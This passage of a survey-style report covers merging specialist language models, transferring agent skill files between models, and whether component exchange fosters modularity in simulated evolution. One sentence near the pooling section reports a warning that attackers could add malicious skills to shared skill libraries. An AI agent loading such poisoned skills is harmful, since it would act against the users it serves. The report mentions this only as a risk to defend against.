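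Better specialists don't always make better merged models. In the language tests in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), training the specialists for 2,048 steps instead of 256 raised their average accuracy from 78.2% to 81.9%, but lowered accuracy after merging by at least 2.4 percentage points with every merging method tested.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found that the effect of longer training depends on the merging method. They merged specialists in five domains, made from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights. Plain averaging worked much worse when the specialists had trained for too long, but methods that discard some of the weight changes worked best with specialists trained well past the usual stopping point. The two studies disagree about methods that discard changes, so engineers would have to test training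 length and merging method together.

Merging failed most clearly in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extended a model with 7 billion weights by training specialists in maths, code, tool use and safety. The maths and code specialists first went through mid-training, which is long training on a large collection of text from their field. When the researchers averaged the specialists' weights, the overall score was 6.5, compared with 31.3 for the starting model. The researchers think the specialists had moved too far apart.

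Without mid-training, the averaged model scored 36.9, but it still lost some abilities. It scored 19.7 on tool use, compared with 46.4 for the specialist and 25.3 for the starting model. Averaging may have done so much damage here because tool use relied on new symbols that the other specialists had not learned to use.

### Averaging repeatedly during training

Averaging models many times during training can keep them from moving too far apart. Federated learning does this when the data has to stay with its owners. In federated averaging, the standard version, a server sends every participant the same weights. Each participant trains on its own data for a while and returns its new weights. The server then averages them and starts the next round. The door-opening robots trained in a similar way.

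A model with one weight, w, shows why this can give a better result than averaging once. Suppose agent A's error is 9w², which is lowest at w = 0, and agent B's error is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If each agent trains alone to its own optimum, averaging their weights gives w = 0.5, with a combined error of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The combined error is lowest at w = 0.1, where it is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9.

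Averaging once misses this compromise because it doesn't account for how much more agent A loses by moving away from its optimum. If the agents average their weights after every small training step, they reach 0.1, because their averaged step reduces the combined error. The more steps they take between averages, the closer the result gets to 0.5.

Frequent averaging requires participants to stay in contact and train at a similar pace. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues write in *FlexOlmo* (2025) that few developers use federated learning for language models because synchronisation has a high overhead and performance suffers. Schemes such as DiLoCo reduce this overhead by communicating less often. Repeated averaging also did worse than exchanging modules in Le and colleagues' tests.

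The table compares these approaches with a third, which keeps the specialists' modules separate.

| Approach | When participants exchange weights | Size of the final model | Can engineers remove one contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging once | After training | Same as the starting model | Only by merging again without it |
| Averaging repeatedly | Throughout training | Same as the starting model | Usually only by retraining |
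| Separate modules with a router | After training | Grows with each module | Yes, if training left the shared parts unchanged |

### Keeping the modules separate

A router selects which modules process each piece of the input. Some methods use one to choose between adapters. For example, Arrow picks the most relevant adapter for each token (a word or part of a word) at every layer.

FlexOlmo does this with larger modules. It is a mixture of experts, which means each layer has several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains a new expert alongside the public one. The public expert and the shared parts stay frozen, so the new experts all learn to work with the same public expert even though they never train together. Without this step, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

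Each expert i also has a list of numbers rᵢ, which starts as a numerical summary of its owner's documents. For each token, the router calculates a score rᵢ · x for every expert, where x is the network's current representation of the token. The experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer sums their outputs using weights based on those scores. Engineers add an expert by adding its block and its list, and can remove it without retraining by deleting both. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed.

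Morrison and colleagues' system, BAR, also combines experts with a router. It unfreezes some of the shared parts during training, because the experts couldn't learn tool use or benefit from reinforcement learning when those parts stayed frozen. BAR then averages the shared parts and trains the router on a small sample of data from every domain.

The table shows average scores from the two studies, which used different benchmarks, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

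| Model | FlexOlmo study | BAR study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.9 | 31.3 |
| Best single specialist | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| Plain average of weights | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| Separate experts with a router | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| One model trained on all domains, lower budget | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all domains, higher budget | 51.5 | 50.5 |

In the FlexOlmo study, the lower budget uses equal computation but half the data, and the higher budget uses all the data but twice the computation. In the BAR study, only the higher budget includes mid-training.

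Plain averaging did worse than the best specialist in both studies, though in the BAR study that specialist had mid-training and the averaged models did not. Shi and colleagues also had a language model choose a specialist for each question, but this didn't solve the problem. The average score was at most 40.8 because the model often picked the wrong specialist.

Separate experts did much better and came close to a model trained on everything. But part of their advantage over a single specialist or an averaged model may come from size. The full version of FlexOlmo has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion for each token, whereas the public model has 7 billion. The comparison with joint training is fairer in the FlexOlmo study, where the jointly trained model was also a mixture of experts. In the BAR study, the models trained on all the data were ordinary ones with 7 billion weights.

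Separate experts are also easier to update. When Morrison and colleagues replaced BAR's code expert with a better one, BAR's coding score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score changed by more than 2 points. But deleting an expert from BAR probably wouldn't remove everything it contributed, because the averaged shared parts would still contain some of its changes. A hidden defect in those changes could also remain. Upgrading the original model requires retraining every expert.

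## Do skills written by one language-model agent help another?

Skills written by one language-model agent often help another, but they do harm often enough that engineers should test a skill with each model that will use it. In one set of 120 transfers between models, 42% raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points and about 30% lowered it. Weak models are especially at risk. In six of eight comparisons, they did worse with a skill that helped a strong model than with no skill. Skills can also carry over to new tasks, especially when each covers a short procedure that many tasks share.

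### The life of a skill file

Voyager (2023), an early example of an agent with its own skill library, played the video game Minecraft. According to *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026), Voyager saved what it learned as programs in a database and later looked up those whose meaning best matched its current task. Its language model's weights never changed. Zhou and colleagues report that it built its skills from successful attempts.

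A skill is now usually a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which holds a short description and the instructions, along with any scripts. Anthropic introduced this format for its Claude models in October 2025. Two months later, it released the format as an open standard so that skills written for Claude should also work in other systems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*.

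By October 2026, more than 70 platforms supported the Agent Skills format and Anthropic counted about a million public skills, according to *AI 智能体的“说明书”转为社区共治*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. People wrote many of these skills, so the total doesn't show how often agents use one another's. That month Anthropic gave up control of the standard, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced it as one of four new projects. The Linux Foundation had formed this body in December 2025 with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

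Suppose an agent has worked out how to fill in a company's expense form. A language model reads the record of the attempt and writes up the procedure, which the agent saves in its library. Another agent with access to that library loads only each skill's description at startup, so it can keep many skills available without loading much text. If a description fits the task, the agent opens the full instructions, and it can run any scripts without reading them.

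Agents load a skill for the wrong tasks if its description is too broad, and never load it if the description is too narrow. Anthropic reported that a tool for rewriting descriptions made agents better at choosing when to load five of its six public document skills, according to @IT's *AIエージェントの「スキル」の品質低下を防ぐ* (2026).

Skills also need revision, partly because the models that use them change. In March 2026, Anthropic released tools that run the same tasks with and without a skill. In its example, Claude passed all the tests with a skill for PDF files and 40% of them without it. If the score with the skill drops after a model update, the skill needs repair. If the score without the skill rises to the same level, the new model may no longer need it.

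Most agents receive a skill as a one-time copy. @IT's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* describes a way to keep skills synchronised, which Anthropic began testing publicly in November 2026. The servers that connect Claude to outside software can now also supply skills. Claude loads the server's current version when it needs a skill, so users don't have to install updates.

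### Skills written by people and by agents

The SkillsBench benchmark measures how much skills help agents in 11 fields, including software, finance and health. In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on it with skills from several sources. The table shows average scores in per cent. In every row except the last, each agent used skills it had written itself with the method named.

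| Source of the skills | Opus 4.6 | GPT 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Agent, in a single pass | 23.9 | 32.2 |
| Skill Creator | 34.7 | 29.2 |
| AutoSkill | 24.7 | 11.2 |
| Memento | 30.1 | 15.6 |
| OpenSkill | 43.6 | 42.1 |
| People | 44.5 | 44.8 |

Skills written by people raised the scores of both GPT 5.2 and Opus 4.6 by 19 to 20 points. Skills that an agent wrote from its own knowledge in a single pass raised GPT 5.2's score but slightly lowered Opus 4.6's. Two of the more elaborate methods, AutoSkill and Memento, left GPT 5.2 well below its score without skills.

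Skills written with OpenSkill, Yan and colleagues' own method, performed nearly as well as the skills written by people. The agent searches documentation, code repositories and other web pages for relevant knowledge, then writes its skills. In a separate session, a language model writes tests based on facts it can check, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The agent revises its skills until they pass the tests, for up to three rounds.

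These scores don't show that the skills would help with new tasks, because OpenSkill writes a set of skills for each test task after reading that task's instructions. OpenSkill also writes its own tests, but these agreed with the real outcome in only 61% of 84 cases, and 43% of the attempts that passed them earned no reward on the hidden tests.

On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% without a skill. When it wrote skills without web searches or tests, its score fell to 74.5%. Adding either searches or tests raised the score to just under 81%, and only the full method, at 82.7%, did better than no skill. Allowing ten rounds of revision instead of three lowered the score to 78.0%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to skills that fit the home-made tests too closely.

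### Moving a skill to another model

In Xie and colleagues' robot experiments, a skill written by a different model helped Kimi K3. Yan and colleagues used SkillsBench to test four weaker models (Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3) with skills that Opus 4.6 had written. OpenSkill's skills helped these models, and Memento's also transferred reasonably well, but they did worse with AutoSkill's skills than with none.

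Yan and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill's skills are too closely tied to the model that wrote them. A simpler explanation is that the skills weren't good in the first place. They didn't help Opus 4.6 either, which scored 24.7% with them and 25.5% without. To show that a skill is tied to one model, researchers would need a skill that helps the model that wrote it but doesn't help others.

*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because its method tests each skill with its author before passing it on. SkillGen first runs an agent on a set of tasks without any skill. For each failure, it finds the most similar success. If the two tasks are of the same type, a language model compares the records and notes what the agent did only in the successful attempt. SkillGen combines these notes with summaries of common successes and failures to write a skill.

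It then runs the agent on a separate set of m tasks, with and without the skill, and calculates the net effect:

(repairs − regressions) / m

A repair is a task that the agent solves only with the skill, and a regression is one that it solves only without it. If a skill produces 9 repairs and 4 regressions on 50 tasks, its net effect is 5/50, or 10%. Testing the skill only on tasks the agent had previously failed would miss the regressions.

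SkillGen uses the results to revise the skill several times and keeps the version with the largest net effect. If that version's gain is too small, SkillGen rejects it and the agent works without a skill. Keeping the best version rather than the latest matters because, by the eighth round, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version up to that point raised it by 8.1. The 8.1-point gain is somewhat inflated because SkillGen chose the best version using the same tasks on which the gain was measured.

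Results on new tasks are more reliable. Ma and colleagues tested eight models on ten sets of tasks. When each model used the skill built from its own attempts, accuracy rose in 50 of the 80 combinations of model and task set, stayed the same in 25 and fell in 5.

Ma and colleagues tested six models with one another's skills on four benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On each benchmark, they gave each model's skill to the other five models, for 120 transfers in total. They compared each receiving model's score with its score without a skill. The skill did no harm in 70% of transfers and raised accuracy by more than 5 points in 42%.

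The 70% overstates how often a borrowed skill is harmless. When SkillGen had rejected a skill, the receiving model got no skill, and Ma and colleagues counted this as a harmless transfer. However, some of the 30% of transfers that lowered accuracy may have done so by chance, because a one-point loss is a single task out of 100.

Even so, skills seem to lower accuracy more often when another model uses them. They did so in about 30% of cases with other models, compared with about 6% with the model that wrote them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests used different mixtures of tasks. Some gap is to be expected, though, since SkillGen had checked each skill only with the model whose attempts it came from. Checking each skill again with the receiving model would catch many of the harmful pairings.

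The strongest models didn't write the most transferable skills. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote the skills that transferred best on average, though it was one of the smallest models in the study. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, GPT-5.4-Nano did.

### Why a strong model's skill can fail a weak one

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that may also apply to these small models. A strong model takes steps that the skill doesn't mention, such as inspecting a file before editing it, so a skill can leave out essential steps and still pass every test with a strong model. A weak model follows only the written steps and fails. A small model's own skill may have to include the missing steps, although Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

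Lan and colleagues gave weaker models public skills that improved a strong model's results, including Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. They then repaired the skills with their own method. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The strong model is gpt-5.4 for the GPT models and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen models.

| Tasks | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Strong model, original skill |
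|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| Spreadsheets | gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| Spreadsheets | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| Treasury documents | gpt-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| Treasury documents | gpt-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
| Data analysis | gpt-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Data analysis | gpt-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
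| Data analysis | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

The original skill helped the weak model in only two of the eight rows. In one spreadsheet task, gpt-4.1-mini stopped checking its work once the file had recalculated without an error, and didn't reopen the workbook to look at the cells it had changed.

A weak model can follow a strong model's procedure more closely and still do worse. The original spreadsheet skill halved the measured difference between how gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4 worked, yet gpt-5.4-mini's pass rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Following most of a procedure may be worse than using a simpler one if the missing steps catch errors.

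### Repairing the skill

Skill Transfer, Lan and colleagues' method, changes the skill but not the weak model's weights. The weak and strong models attempt the same training tasks with the same skill, and the method keeps only the tasks that the strong model solves within five attempts. A language model then turns each pair of records into two lists of steps. Each step gets a specific name and one of six general roles, such as preparing, carrying out the main action, checking or saving.

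The method pairs steps from the two lists in order, choosing the pairing with the lowest total penalty. A pair's penalty is 0 if both the role and the name match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the name matches, and 1 if neither does. Each unpaired step also adds a penalty of 1. The distance between the two procedures is the total penalty divided by the total number of steps in both lists.

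Suppose the strong model reads a workbook, writes a formula, checks the result and saves the file. The weak model does the same without the check. Three steps match and one has no counterpart, so the cost is 1 and the distance is 1/7, or 0.14. If the weak model also writes the formula differently, the cost rises to 1.5 and the distance to 0.21.

Because the distance is only a summary, a language model compares the steps themselves to decide what to change, looking for differences that recur across tasks. Another model then edits the skill to require steps the weak model left out, with a way to tell when each is complete, and to forbid harmful extra steps. The weak model tries the tasks again. If the same problem remains, the next edit replaces the failed instruction with a different kind of fix. After up to six edits, the method keeps the version that scores best on 30 separate tasks.

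The repaired skill beat both the original skill and no skill in all eight comparisons. It also beat or tied EvoSkill, a rival method that revises a skill by studying the weak model's failures without comparing them to a strong model's attempts. Some of the gains over no skill were very small, such as one question out of 70 for gpt-4.1-mini on the Treasury documents.

The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped gpt-5.4, which hadn't needed the repair. Its pass rate rose from 67.5% with the original skill to 76.5% with the version for gpt-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the version for gpt-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues think gpt-5.4 had only sometimes taken the steps that the original skill left out. This suggests that the original skill had gaps for every model, and that the gaps were easier to find with weak models.

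Writing down the missing steps can't give a model an ability it lacks. Even with the repaired skill, gpt-4.1-mini completed only 18.6% of the Treasury tasks, compared with 57.1% for gpt-5.4 with the original skill. Skill Transfer also can't help with tasks that no available model can solve, because it needs a strong model that can already do them.

### Moving a skill to another task

EvoSkill, developed by Alzubi and colleagues, provides a simple test of whether skills transfer to a new benchmark. One agent attempts the training questions. A second agent compares the failed attempts with the correct answers and proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one. A third writes the skill folder. EvoSkill keeps a small set of the best versions of the agent, and adds a new version only if it scores well enough on separate validation questions. The underlying model, Opus 4.5 in these experiments,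 stays the same.

EvoSkill raised accuracy from 26.6% to 38.7% on SealQA, a set of factual questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. One of EvoSkill's skills was to try other readings of the search terms and check several sources before answering. Alzubi and colleagues then gave this skill, unchanged, to an agent answering questions from BrowseComp, another test of web research, and accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%.

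The gain is about seven questions out of 128, which could be partly luck. The two benchmarks also involve similar work. The result is reasonable evidence that advice on searching the web helps with other web searches, but it is little evidence about less similar tasks.

In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested more widely which skills carry over, running 11 models on 809 tasks involving simulated apps, office documents and data analysis. Each agent worked through the tasks in order, wrote skills as it went, and retrieved the five most similar ones when it needed them.

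Some agents wrote one skill after each whole task. Others divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each one. The agents wrote skills either as text or as code. Feng and colleagues compared every version with the same kind of agent working without skills, so they didn't count the effect of dividing up the work as an effect of the skills. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

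| Skills cover | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and 4.1 points when written as code, while subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. The effects varied widely between models. On the app tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with whole-task code, while Qwen3-235B's rose from 7.4% to 18.0% with whole-task text.

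A whole-task skill is hard to reuse because it mixes useful steps with details of one job. For example, a skill for splitting a dinner bill with a friend through a payment app is unlikely to suit the next task, but logging in to the app is part of many tasks. Agents that normally worked on whole tasks also did better with the subtask agents' skills than with their own on all three benchmarks, so the benefit came at least partly from the skills themselves.

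Whole-task skills might have done less harm if the agents had checked them first. The agents in this study wrote skills after both failed and successful attempts, and they had no test like SkillGen's to reject bad ones. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens when agents save every skill they write than of how well a carefully tested whole-task skill could work.

### Predicting which skills will be useful

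Feng and colleagues also devised a score that predicts a skill's usefulness from its text and the task descriptions alone. It multiplies two quantities. Specificity is the probability that the skill resembles its closest task at least as much as two randomly chosen tasks resemble each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread across all N tasks:

abstractness = exp(H) / N

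H is the entropy of the skill's similarities to the tasks after they are converted into weights that add up to one. It is highest when all the weights are equal.

With four tasks, a skill for splitting one particular dinner bill might have a similarity of 0.8 to one task and 0.2 to each of the others, which gives an abstractness of about 0.26, close to the minimum of 0.25. A skill for logging in might have a similarity of 0.5 to all four, which gives an abstractness of 1. If the specificity of the dinner skill is 1 and that of the login skill is 0.7, their final scores are 0.26 and 0.7. A very vague skill, such as "work carefully", could also be equally similar to every task, but its low specificity would keep its score low.

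Agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they had retrieved higher-scoring skills. Between the group of tasks with the lowest-scoring skills and the group with the highest, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for whole-task agents and from 22.8% to 31.0% for subtask agents. This could happen even if the skills didn't help, because tasks that resemble many others may be easier.

To rule that out, Feng and colleagues divided a library at its median score and had the agent repeat the same tasks with each half. The agent succeeded more often with the higher-scoring half, for both whole-task and subtask skills. The score should therefore be useful for choosing which skills to remove from a library, although it can't detect a relevant skill that contains bad advice.

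### Pooling skills from separate runs

Agents that improve themselves can each keep their own skills or pool them. Alzubi and colleagues compared these approaches on OfficeQA, which asks questions about decades of US Treasury documents. They ran EvoSkill separately with 12, 24 and 36 training questions, then combined the skills from independent runs into one library. When two skills overlapped, they kept the one from the higher-scoring run.

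Without skills, the agent answered 60.6% of the questions exactly right. With skills from the separate runs, it reached 63.4%, 65.8% and 64.5%, and with the pooled library it reached about 68%. Alzubi and colleagues conclude that the runs exposed different weaknesses and so produced complementary skills.

That is plausible, but the pooled library beat the best single run by only four or five questions, and the researchers evaluated each version once. The pooled library also used several runs' worth of computation, so a fairer comparison would be with one long run that used the same total amount. More training questions alone probably wouldn't close the gap, since the run with 36 did slightly worse than the run with 24.

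The researchers also controlled every run, so they knew which version of a skill had the better record. Agents that pool skills with unknown parties may have no such record, and Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious skills to a library.

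## Does sharing make learned components more modular?

Exchanging components can make them more modular, but the best evidence comes from simulated evolution, not AI agents. In the most direct experiment, self-copying programs that swapped stretches of code became more modular than programs that didn't. Simulated gene networks also became more modular when they exchanged parts, although the most successful networks often weren't the most modular. Systems such as MOSAIC can't show whether sharing has this effect on AI agents, because their designers divided the agents' knowledge into modules before sharing began.

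The hypothesis is that a component becomes more self-contained if it is repeatedly combined with different components. Suppose a robot's door-opening module always works with the same navigation module, which always stops 40 centimetres from the door. The door module can come to depend on that distance without anyone noticing. If engineers repeatedly move it to robots that stop at other distances, only versions that measure the distance will keep working.

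### Mixability

The argument comes from evolutionary biology. Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, so it often breaks up combinations of genes that work especially well together. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, argued that this is an essential part of what sex does, whereas biologists had usually treated it as a problem that any explanation of sex must overcome. In their account, sex favours versions of a gene with high "mixability", the ability to perform well in many combinations.

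The mixability of a component a is its average score over the partners it may meet:

M(a) = Σ p(b) × w(a, b)

Here p(b) is how common partner b is, and w(a, b) is how well a and b perform together. The table shows an example with three equally common partners.

| Component | With partner 1 | With partner 2 | With partner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Generalist | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.3 |

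If a population starts with equal numbers of all six combinations, and whole combinations reproduce in proportion to their scores, the specialist paired with partner 1 makes up 96% of it after ten rounds. If the components are instead paired afresh every round, with the three partners still equally common, the specialist doesn't stay with partner 1. Its growth then depends on its average score across all three partners, and after ten rounds the generalist outnumbers it by about ten to one.

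Simons Foundation's *why sex* (2010) describes simulations with the same pattern. One pair of gene versions was especially fit, while two other versions worked well in many different combinations. The fit pair gradually took over when the population reproduced asexually, and the other two versions took over when it reproduced sexually.

*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) restates the idea in game-theoretic terms. Each gene is a player, each version of the gene is a strategy, and a strategy's expected payoff is its mixability. It also notes that the original argument for mixability relied on extensive simulations with randomly generated fitness values. Livnat, Papadimitriou and Feldman later derived the effect mathematically in *An analytical contrast between fitness maximization and selection for mixability*, but only for a simple case.

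Mixability is more useful if it extends to new combinations. In the models in *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, the gene versions that did best in existing combinations were also the most likely to do well in the much larger number of untested ones. The equivalent for shared AI components would be a module that works with new agents because it has already worked with many others.

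### From good mixers to modules

*Sex, mixability, and modularity* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2010) connects mixability to modularity by arguing that sex is the reason genes make separate contributions to fitness. If a gene version does well whatever its partners are, its contribution doesn't depend on theirs. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genes give rise to traits, accepts that selection for mixability should increase modularity, and adds that researchers have only begun to work out the consequences.

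However, a module that works with unfamiliar partners isn't necessarily specialised. The door-opening module could do this by measuring its distance from the door, in which case it would still only handle doors. It could also include a complete navigation routine and not use the robot's own. Both versions can be swapped between robots, but the second does two jobs and duplicates the navigation each robot already has.

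The argument also depends on the partners staying varied. In the example above, partner 1, the specialist's ideal partner, does well with either component, averaging 8 where the other partners average 4.5. If the partners compete too, partner 1 becomes more common. Once it makes up more than half of all partners, which takes two rounds with these numbers, the specialist has the higher average and exchange favours it.

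This matters because AI agents are often built from very similar components. If almost every agent uses the same backbone or language model, a shared component can succeed by relying on that model's peculiarities, however often agents share it. Livnat and colleagues found that selection for mixability operates while a population is still evolving towards its final state, when many combinations are still competing.

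### Programs that swap code

In *Digital Sex*, Misevic (2006) tested the effect of exchange directly using Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. A program gets more time if it evolves the ability to do any of nine logical calculations. He ran 200 populations of up to 3,600 programs for more than 10,000 generations. All the populations evolved in the same environment and started from programs that could copy themselves but couldn't do any of the calculations.

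In 100 of the populations, each new program was a mutated copy of one parent. In the other 100, two newly copied programs exchanged a continuous stretch of code before entering the population. The programs had no control over how they were paired.

To find out which instructions each calculation needed, Misevic replaced every instruction in turn with one that did nothing and checked which calculations stopped working. He did this for ten programs from each population and calculated two measures of modularity.

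Physical modularity measures how close together the instructions for a calculation are. For one calculation it is 1 − 2d/L, where d is the average distance between its instructions and L is the length of the program. The code forms a loop, so two instructions can be at most L/2 apart. In a program of 100 instructions, a calculation that needs two neighbouring instructions scores 0.98, and one that needs two on opposite sides of the loop scores 0. A program's score is the average over all the calculations it can do.

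Functional modularity measures how little the calculations overlap in the instructions they need. It is 0 if all the calculations need exactly the same instructions and 1 if no two share any.

| Average per population | With exchange | Without exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Physical modularity | 0.824 | 0.699 |
| Functional modularity | 0.838 | 0.766 |
| β (1 means no net interaction between mutations) | 0.929 | 0.862 |

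Programs that exchanged code were more modular on both measures. The differences were about 1.4 and 0.8 standard deviations, so the two sets of populations overlapped but differed clearly on average. Misevic tried several other measures of modularity in pilot experiments and reached similar conclusions.

The last row comes from a test of whether mutations affect one another. Misevic made up to ten random changes to each program and fitted the average result to log W(m) = −αmᵝ, where W(m) is the fitness that remains after m changes. If β is 1, each change reduces fitness by the same proportion on average, regardless of how many others there are. β was closer to 1 in the programs that exchanged code, as expected from the mixability argument if their parts depend less on one another. These programs also lost less fitness from a single mutation, which is a measure of robustness.

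Program length could have distorted these results. Longer programs tended to be more modular, and programs more than doubled in length in 35 populations with exchange, compared with 9 without. Misevic repeated the analysis without those 44 populations, and then ran new experiments in which programs couldn't double in length. In both checks, programs from populations without exchange were now longer on average, but the differences in modularity and in the effects of mutations stayed in the same direction, and all but one remained statistically significant.

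The same checks removed the fitness advantage that populations with exchange had shown in the original runs. After the corrections, populations without exchange were slightly fitter, though not significantly. Exchange therefore made programs more modular but not reliably better.

### What counts as the unit of exchange

Besides mixability, Misevic's result could also be explained by swaps being less likely to split a calculation whose instructions are close together. The programs swapped stretches of code that began and ended at random points. If two instructions are a fraction f of the program's loop apart, the chance that exactly one of them lies in the swapped stretch is 2f(1 − f). In a program of 100 instructions, this is 50% for instructions on opposite sides of the loop and 2% for neighbours.

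When agents exchange whole masks, adapters or skill files, no random cuts push the parts of a component closer together, so the only remaining pressure toward modularity is the need to work with varied partners. Misevic's experiment can't separate the two pressures, although the mutation test is harder to explain by random cuts alone.

Other models suggest that exchange promotes modularity only when the environment changes. In the model in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), individuals exchange pieces of genetic material. Modularity increased faster when the environment changed more often, and a constant environment didn't promote it. *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2007) similarly proposes that changing conditions select for structures that adapt quickly. It also proposes laboratory tests and notes that some yeasts can reproduce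 with or without sex.

Misevic's programs became more modular under exchange even though their environment didn't change. The results may be compatible, because his programs started out unable to do any calculations and had to acquire up to nine. Much as in a changing environment, they had to keep adding new abilities without breaking the ones they already had.

### Measuring modularity with Q

Avida programs are lists of instructions, but many other systems are networks, for which researchers often measure modularity with Q. It compares the share of links that fall inside modules with the share to expect if the links were random:

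Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

The sum is over the modules. L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number of links inside a given module, and d is the number of link ends attached to that module's nodes.

Two triangles joined by a single link form a network with seven links, three inside each triangle. Each triangle has seven of the 14 link ends, six from its own links and one from the connecting link. Counted as a module, each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179 to Q, so Q is about 0.36. If all six nodes count as one module, Q is 1 − 1 = 0.

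If a second link joins the triangles, Q falls to 0.25, even if that link carries no useful information. Q counts links but doesn't measure what passes through them or what the modules do, which is why Béna and Goodman's network could score fairly high without specialising. Q also depends on how researchers divide the network and, in neural networks, on how they convert connections of varying strength into links.

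### Gene networks that exchange parts

*Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018) used Q to compare simulated gene networks that evolved with and without exchange. Each network had ten genes that could switch one another on or off. For the first 500 of 2,000 generations, the networks evolved to restore one target pattern of active genes after random disturbances. After that, they had to restore two targets. Half the genes had the same settings in both targets, and the other half had opposite settings, so the researchers treated the halves as separate modules.

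One kind of exchange cut the networks at any of nine points. The other always cut at the boundary between the two modules, so it kept each module whole. The table shows averages for the best networks in the final generation, from 40 runs of each version.

| Exchange | Q | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.196 | 0.9476 |
| Cut at any of nine points | 0.292 | 0.9446 |
| Cut at the module boundary | 0.339 | 0.9488 |

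Both kinds of exchange increased modularity. Networks became most modular when the researchers specified where the modules were, so part of the effect reflects their choice. Exchange that could cut at any point didn't significantly change fitness compared with no exchange, which resembles Misevic's corrected result.

Modularity fell when the researchers copied the ten best networks unchanged into each new generation, with Q dropping from 0.339 to 0.274. This fits the mixability argument, because a successful combination no longer had to survive reshuffling. But Q also fell, to 0.278, when they copied no networks unchanged and instead made competition for reproduction much harsher. Qin and colleagues suspect that any search that favors immediate success too strongly makes modularity less likely.

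### Modular networks didn't take over

Qin and colleagues write that modular designs generally spread through a whole population in nature, but in their simulations these designs remained fairly rare. From each run that used exchange at the module boundary, they compared the fittest of the most modular networks with the least modular of the fittest ones. The more modular group had an average Q of 0.50 and a fitness of 0.9482, while the less modular group had a Q of 0.17 and a slightly higher fitness of 0.9502. In a harder version with 15 genes and seven targets, the fitness gap was larger, with 0.9100 for the more modular group and 0.9419 for the less modular one.

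Qin and colleagues conclude that less modular networks generally recovered their targets better, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. They chose the less modular networks for their fitness, so these could hardly have scored lower than the more modular ones. Fitness also depended on 75 random disturbances that changed every generation, so choosing the fittest networks partly meant choosing lucky ones. In the simpler version, the fittest networks had reached the highest score the formula allows, 1 − e⁻³ or 0.9502, so a more modular network could not have scored higher.

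In a second test, the researchers took the 40 fit but less modular networks from the simpler version and deleted every link between the two modules. Fitness rose in 24 of the 40, which suggests that modularity would have helped many of them. One network's fitness rose from 0.9472 to 0.9502, the maximum, after it lost 20% of its links.

Evolution hadn't found these improvements, although they were only a few deletions away and the mutation rule favoured deleting links at that point. Qin and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that random changes in the fitness scores may have kept evolution from reaching the better networks. Yet when they removed those changes by using the same disturbances throughout, modularity didn't emerge at all with a standard evolutionary algorithm, even though exchange always happened at the module boundary.

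The result is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, that exchange alone is enough to make modular components the most common. Modular components may work better but still not spread if the search can't find them.

### Varying goals and connection costs

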